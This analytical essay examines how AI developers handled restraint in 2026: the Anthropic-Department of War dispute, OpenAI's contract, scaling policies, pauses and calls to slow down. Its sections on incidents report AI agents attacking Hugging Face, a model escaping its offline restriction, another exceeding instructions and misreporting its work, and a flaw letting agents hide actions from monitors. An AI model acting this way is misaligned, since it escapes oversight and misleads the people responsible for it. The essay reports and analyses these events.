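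On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. That law does not require hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had once refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. Lin had dismissed that incident because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

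The judges also disagreed about why the department had acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court found the department was responding to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Any company that keeps the same limits risks the same treatment if the appeals court is right. If Lin is right, a company might avoid punishment by refusing quietly, but then its rivals could not respond to its restraint because they would not know about it.

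Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. In late November, Lin's order still blocked the government-wide ban, but the department could keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

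Supporters of the department argue that it needs to be sure its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

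### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two match Anthropic's, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published part of the contract, whose wording is looser than the list.

| | **Anthropic's terms** | **OpenAI's published terms** |
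|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | Most uses, after Anthropic agreed to drop other restrictions | All lawful purposes |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
| **Weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
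| **Means of checking** | Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude | OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and its cleared staff take part |

On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added the surveillance clause shown in the table. The original version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

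Critics doubted that these terms matched OpenAI's red lines. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the company offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticising a direct competitor.

The weapons clause is the easiest to question because it forbids using OpenAI's models to direct a weapon only where a law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons. OpenAI replied that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud rules out controlling a drone that has lost its connection,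 but perhaps not one that receives its targets over a data link.

OpenAI also said its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to current laws and policies. The published wording gives a date for the weapons directive, but it has no general clause tying the contract to the current versions of the other laws. The full contract might clarify this, but OpenAI published only extracts.

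OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written limits, while OpenAI has some chance of noticing a violation if its filters work as described. But filters are better at catching an obvious request than a surveillance programme split into thousands of ordinary-looking searches.

### Did the refused uses go ahead with a rival?

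Contracts moved to Anthropic's competitors, as Hegseth had predicted when he mentioned his other vendors. OpenAI took one within hours. One of Anthropic's partners also switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

It is less clear whether the uses Anthropic refused also moved to OpenAI. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. No public evidence shows that the department has used OpenAI's models for either refused purpose, although much of the work is secret. Project Maven is a clearer case of substitution, because other companies continued the work that Google's employees had objected to.

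The department did not fully replace Claude either. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By April, news reports cited in the court case said the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software vulnerabilities. A customer may still want a company's product even after a rival has taken over the contract in an evening.

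### Did the refusal bring support?

A public refusal might also lead rivals to adopt similar limits, as in Amodei's Race to the Top. OpenAI stated the same two limits as Anthropic within a day. It also asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms and opposed the supply-chain label. Within three days of announcing its deal, amid public criticism, OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause. Altman described the limits as existing OpenAI principles, so Anthropic may not have inspired them. But Anthropic's refusal had made these two uses the main question about OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI might not have renegotiated without that attention.

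Employees of Anthropic's competitors also supported it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court, in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of leading AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. These briefs show sympathy but do not show that anyone changed jobs. Google's employees had more effect in 2018, when they protested against their own employer.

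Customers' reactions were mixed. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the days after the refusal. Downloads are a poor guide to revenue, however, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction in March prevented much of this loss, so the cost of the refusal is unknown.

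Investors seem to have forgiven Anthropic's refusal. When the company's shares began trading in November, it was worth almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. That valuation probably reflects demand for Claude more than investors' views of the refusal. A smaller company without a court order might not have survived the same treatment, and other developers may have concluded as much.

### Why a use restriction can leave speed untouched

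Anthropic kept both its red lines at considerable risk, but there is no sign that it slowed down. In the same week, it loosened its promise to delay dangerous models. It announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order. Google's list was also still in force when the company announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

The two-developer game shows why. Suppose that refusing certain customers lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, whether or not it is careful. Against a careful rival, it would then get 2.5 instead of 3 from being careful and 3.5 instead of 4 from rushing, so rushing would still be better by 1.

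A use restriction could slow the race if it mainly reduced what a developer gains by winning alone. An enforced ban on using AI to achieve military dominance might do this for governments, because dominance is a large part of what they imagine they would gain. The two uses that Anthropic refused were worth far less to a company, since Anthropic's whole agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year.

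Some restrictions may even give developers a reason to move faster. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a more capable model could remove that objection. Having a leading model also strengthened the company's position. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening Anthropic, and officials were discussing Mythos with the company weeks after banning its products. A company that wants its refusals to be taken seriously therefore has a reason to stay at the frontier.

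## Have developers stopped at the capability limits they set themselves?

Capability thresholds, unlike use restrictions, are meant to limit development. Developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, mostly because a model had misbehaved rather than because it had reached a capability threshold.

### How a capability threshold works

A developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which it would become serious. It then tests its new models for that ability. The developer promises to halt training or hold back the release if a model reaches that level before the required safeguards are ready.

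Anthropic has taken its threshold for chemical and biological weapons through every step except the last. The threshold concerns a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tested for this with biology questions, probing by experts, and trials that compared people's plans with and without the model's help. The safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

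In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Anthropic (2026) described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable. However, a developer that writes its own standard can lower it when it is about to fall short. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to cover theft by some insiders.

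The tests also failed to settle whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick ones, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. Barrett and Dannenberg's players similarly stopped cooperating once they were unsure where the danger began.

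### How the promise to stop changed

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Its central promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. By 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

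Governments encouraged developers to set such limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish its policy before the next summit, in February 2025. METR has counted 12 such policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories have not published one that METR recognises.

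The Seoul commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals did not stop. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its own framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

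Anthropic went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
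- **Every competitor is careful.** Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. Epoch AI has found that leads are short, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that it is far ahead. The promise about careful competitors is conditional, like being careful in the two-developer game only when the rival is almost certain to be careful too. If every developer adopted it, each could end up waiting for the others to be the first to show that they are careful. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, which could give competitors some of the evidence they need.

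The policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its development work and a published risk assessment. It says it cannot guarantee by itself that such advanced AI will be safe.

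### The companies' reasons

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

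Anthropic also argued that nobody could meet some of the old requirements alone. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to stop for years once it had a sufficiently advanced model. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

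An Anthropic employee gave a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Commenters on the post disputed how firm the promise had been. One pointed to an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

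Tegmark blames the companies for the race they now cite, telling Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism applies less to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, because Anthropic had publicly supported some regulation. But a law would have solved the problem Anthropic describes, because it would have bound its competitors too.

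The theoretical models disagree about what Anthropic gave up. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partly, if at all, to one laboratory's restraint. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing promise to slow down makes competitors slow down too. Anthropic dropped its promise before any AI model had forced it to stop, so neither prediction was tested. The promise was also so open to revision that it may not have been convincing enough to test the second model. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0.

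New laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish safety frameworks, but don't necessarily make their voluntary promises legally binding. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate compliance document in May 2026, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. A company could therefore change a voluntary promise and still meet its legal obligations.

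### What audits have measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had kept eight earlier commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Fifteen companies had made these commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The researchers used a detailed scoring guide to grade what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they did not disclose.

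The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded, grades companies on a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index. Its expert panel uses public information and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind received C, and the other five companies were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The panel grades companies against its own view of good practice, so a company could keep all its promises and still get low grades.

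Neither audit tested whether a company would stop at a threshold. The White House commitments contained no promise to stop, and the index does not measure how companies behave once they reach a limit. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not results. The chemical industry's certification also covered only procedures.

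Inspectors can find more when they have inside access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

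### The stops of 2026

The main stops before Anthropic's delay of November 2026 were these:

| | Trigger | Length | Scope | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's summer pause** | Mainly the break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Delayed research and extra monitoring |
| **OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra** | A capability threshold | About three and a half weeks | Work below a new security standard, and the release | Later release and restricted features |
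| **Anthropic's summer halts** | Incidents during testing | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | Delayed training |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | 11 days of frontier work |
| **The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra** | Poor results in alignment tests | No end date given | One model's release | A launch planned for October |

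Only the slowdown of GPT-6 Astra began with a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

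OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that confirmed the result. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In an assessment guided by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. Results like these are much clearer than those of the biology tests, because an attack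 on a computer either works or doesn't, and a developer can safely try it.

On 1 September OpenAI officially placed Astra at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

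The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did, but it is less clear whether OpenAI fully kept its promise. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified new controls at once and let work that met them continue. This may satisfy the wording, though OpenAI both designed the controls and judged whether they were adequate. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The two sets of tests used different conditions, so both results could be correct.

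It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost by slowing down, because it did not miss an announced release date. Fear after the Hugging Face incident might have led the company to do much of the same work without a threshold. Even so, OpenAI had published the threshold long before, and the threshold's effects on monitoring and access to the model were specific to Astra's cyber abilities. The case is therefore better evidence for thresholds than any earlier one.

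### Stops that followed incidents

OpenAI's summer pause had more than one cause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI suspended some uses of its models in research and later stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and Astra's early test results. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But *Path to Astra* describes the two weeks as a pause after the incident to strengthen the company's systems. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

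OpenAI reported "great cost" without giving a total. It estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to research may have cost it much more.

Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). At the end of the month, though, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including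 one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning and halted outside cyber evaluations. Both companies had alarming incidents of their own that summer, so the similar pauses are poor evidence that either was responding to the other's restraint.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that should have been offline got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. OpenAI broke this rule if the September alert was highest-priority.

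The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The promise to wait for better safeguards had a visible effect, but OpenAI made it after the incident.

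OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking and, in some tests, did not accurately report what it had done. Neither an incident nor a capability threshold prompted the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also covers the company's confirmation. Jain said that training a model to persist with difficult tasks can also make it more willing to exceed its authority. OpenAI visibly lost a planned launch, but it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a worse product.

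### A threshold for automated research

Limits on AI that does AI research could matter most for racing, because the first developer to cross one might pull away from its rivals. They are also among the hardest to define. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided over whether red lines would help.

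The participants thought red lines were hard to define. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about. A score on a programming test is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being able to improve itself. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year is also somewhat hard to measure, because the company would have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without the model.

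A researcher who had worked at a frontier company raised another worry, that a red line set too early could hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another participant, still at such a company, thought developers might reach a threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Anthropic has already made a similar judgment about its first policy's threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 it decided that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that required only further testing and faster preparation.

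Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One called verification "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unacceptable surveillance. Ordinary software tools already help build AI, which makes it hard to say when self-improvement begins.

The interviews cannot show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, and they used Claude to help classify the answers. The interviews also took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

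Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly provides this by requiring the company to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days if it uses a model internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic does not have to stop the research in the meantime.

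## Do joint calls to slow down change what AI companies do?

Each stop in 2026 was a single company's decision. That autumn, the heads of competing companies also began calling for the whole industry to slow down. If such calls work, the companies should have behaved differently after September than earlier in the year, and nothing else should explain the change equally well.

### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

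Employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, before Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

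He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want training to stop and expected progress to keep seeming fast.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three without slowing the training of its next model.

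On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Altman backed him. The next day, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no agreement and no public reply from another laboratory. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, and a few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement on human control.

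### Two proposals on the same day

Amodei wants a law, whereas OpenAI wants common standards and has not settled who would enforce them.

| | **Amodei's proposal** | **OpenAI's proposal** |
|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Dangerous training, internal use and release, and the use of new models to build better ones | How far superintelligence may exceed people, and progress past a series of thresholds |
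| **How to measure it** | Risk assessments, tests and audits | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| **How long to wait** | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation | Until the developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
| **Who enforces it** | Public authorities, which could block training, use or release | Left open |

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's principles. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and host embedded evaluators. A government agency or a licensed third party would test the models, and regulators could extend the 60-to-90-day period. These rules would cover much of the harm a model can do before customers have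 access to it.

OpenAI's proposal ties its limits to a positive vision of human empowerment, which OpenAI describes as "the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. In the two-developer game, this vision could raise the payoff when both developers are careful without making it more attractive to win recklessly, since a company that lost control of its AI would also lose the future it wanted. But a rival could endorse the whole proposal without changing its plans, because OpenAI set no level for the first threshold and no date.

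OpenAI made a similar suggestion three and a half years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also expected the world to eventually need an international authority to inspect systems and require audits. OpenAI has since found a possible way to measure capability, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the new text leaves the role of governments open.

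### What a limit on perplexity would catch

A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower score means better prediction, and zero is perfect. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

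If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the mathematical model about 47%. A score of 0.70 would mean 50%. Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki acknowledged that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which scores. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70, but they would not know whether the danger began there. This kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

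A developer could also make much better products without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from reasoning and from training after the first stage, which perplexity doesn't capture. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have ruled out the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI released until late 2025. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, has improved quickly again since then, so the limit might restrict more now. One METR employee, speaking personally, considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers are learning to get more out of the same chips.

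Comparing companies is even harder. A model that divides text into longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so it gets a worse score for the same skill. Developers could correct for this by measuring the score per character, but they would also need a common set of test documents that none of them had used in training. OpenAI calculated its figures with internal software, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to TechCrunch's reporting in InfoCom. A limit would make this problem worse, because developers normally want their models to score well, but a developer close to the limit would gain by making its model look less capable.

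OpenAI accepted some disadvantage by publishing the figures, since they show competitors how advanced it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked the company and said it had disclosed more than Anthropic. But without an agreed limit, a rival can also learn from the scores that it has a chance to catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions.

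### What companies did after 12 September

Most of the dates for Anthropic come from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Google announced its releases in posts by Koray Kavukcuoglu. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the first Gemini 4 model, and a second post with the same title announced its public release. The later announcements are *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

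| **Date in 2026** | **Company** | **What it did** |
|---|---|---|
| **20 September** | OpenAI | Began its 11-day pause |
| **22 September** | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| **Late September** | Anthropic | Released Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| **Late September** | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.1 Sol and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **29 September** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Signed the White House Accord |
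| **30 September** | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first for a few testers |
| **13 October** | Google | Opened Argon to the public |
| **26 October** | Anthropic | Disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its share filing |
| **28 October** | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Carbon, at first for selected security professionals |
| **29 October** | Anthropic | Ended an 11-week stay by METR's evaluators |
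| **9 November** | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| **10 November** | Google | Opened Carbon to the public |
| **By mid-November** | OpenAI | Had GPT-6.2 Sol on the market |
| **18 November** | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| **19 November** | Anthropic | Began trading on the stock market |
| **22 November** | OpenAI | Published its perplexity figures |
| **30 November** | Anthropic | Described the delay as at least six weeks and announced its 14-day rule |

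The calls did not stop new products. The industry releases models almost weekly, but *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) singled out late September as especially busy. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reported that Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 59 when it was announced. Three weeks later, Neon scored 61 but ranked only third. Google did limit Argon and Carbon to restricted groups for 13 days each before opening them to everyone, which shows some care but only a short delay.

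Releases are a poor test over such a short period, though. Companies had probably been working on the autumn's models for months before Amodei's first essay, and he had said he wanted slower improvement, not a halt. A real slowdown would first delay the start of training for new models. Anthropic's delay is the clearest example, although the company continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time.

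Mynavi News reported that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from work such as reinforcement learning and pretraining to safety and related work, and is moving over 100 more. This is harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay is, because it takes those employees off the work of making the next model more capable. However, the numbers come from Anthropic itself.

### Did the calls cause it?

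Some of this conduct began before the joint calls. METR's evaluators arrived at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. The company had held back Mythos from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Holding back a finished model is different from postponing training, but Anthropic was evidently willing to delay a release by four months without a joint call.

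It is also hard to find a rival that responded to the delay. Google announced Carbon two days after Anthropic disclosed the delay, far too soon for the disclosure to have affected Google's plans. OpenAI's pause came earlier and followed an incident. As of early December, the best evidence of matching was still Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Signing the accord is weaker evidence, particularly for Meta and xAI, because the accord required no company to delay anything.

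Incidents may explain both the calls to slow down and Anthropic's training delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, had caused the delay. But he had named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his first essay, so the attack could have made Anthropic more cautious even if nobody had called for a slower pace.

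Security work explains the delay about as well as any wish to slow the field, since the work would have been useful even if no rival had slowed down too. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and to protect its next model's weights from theft, and the weights were valuable enough to give it a commercial reason to do so. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters.

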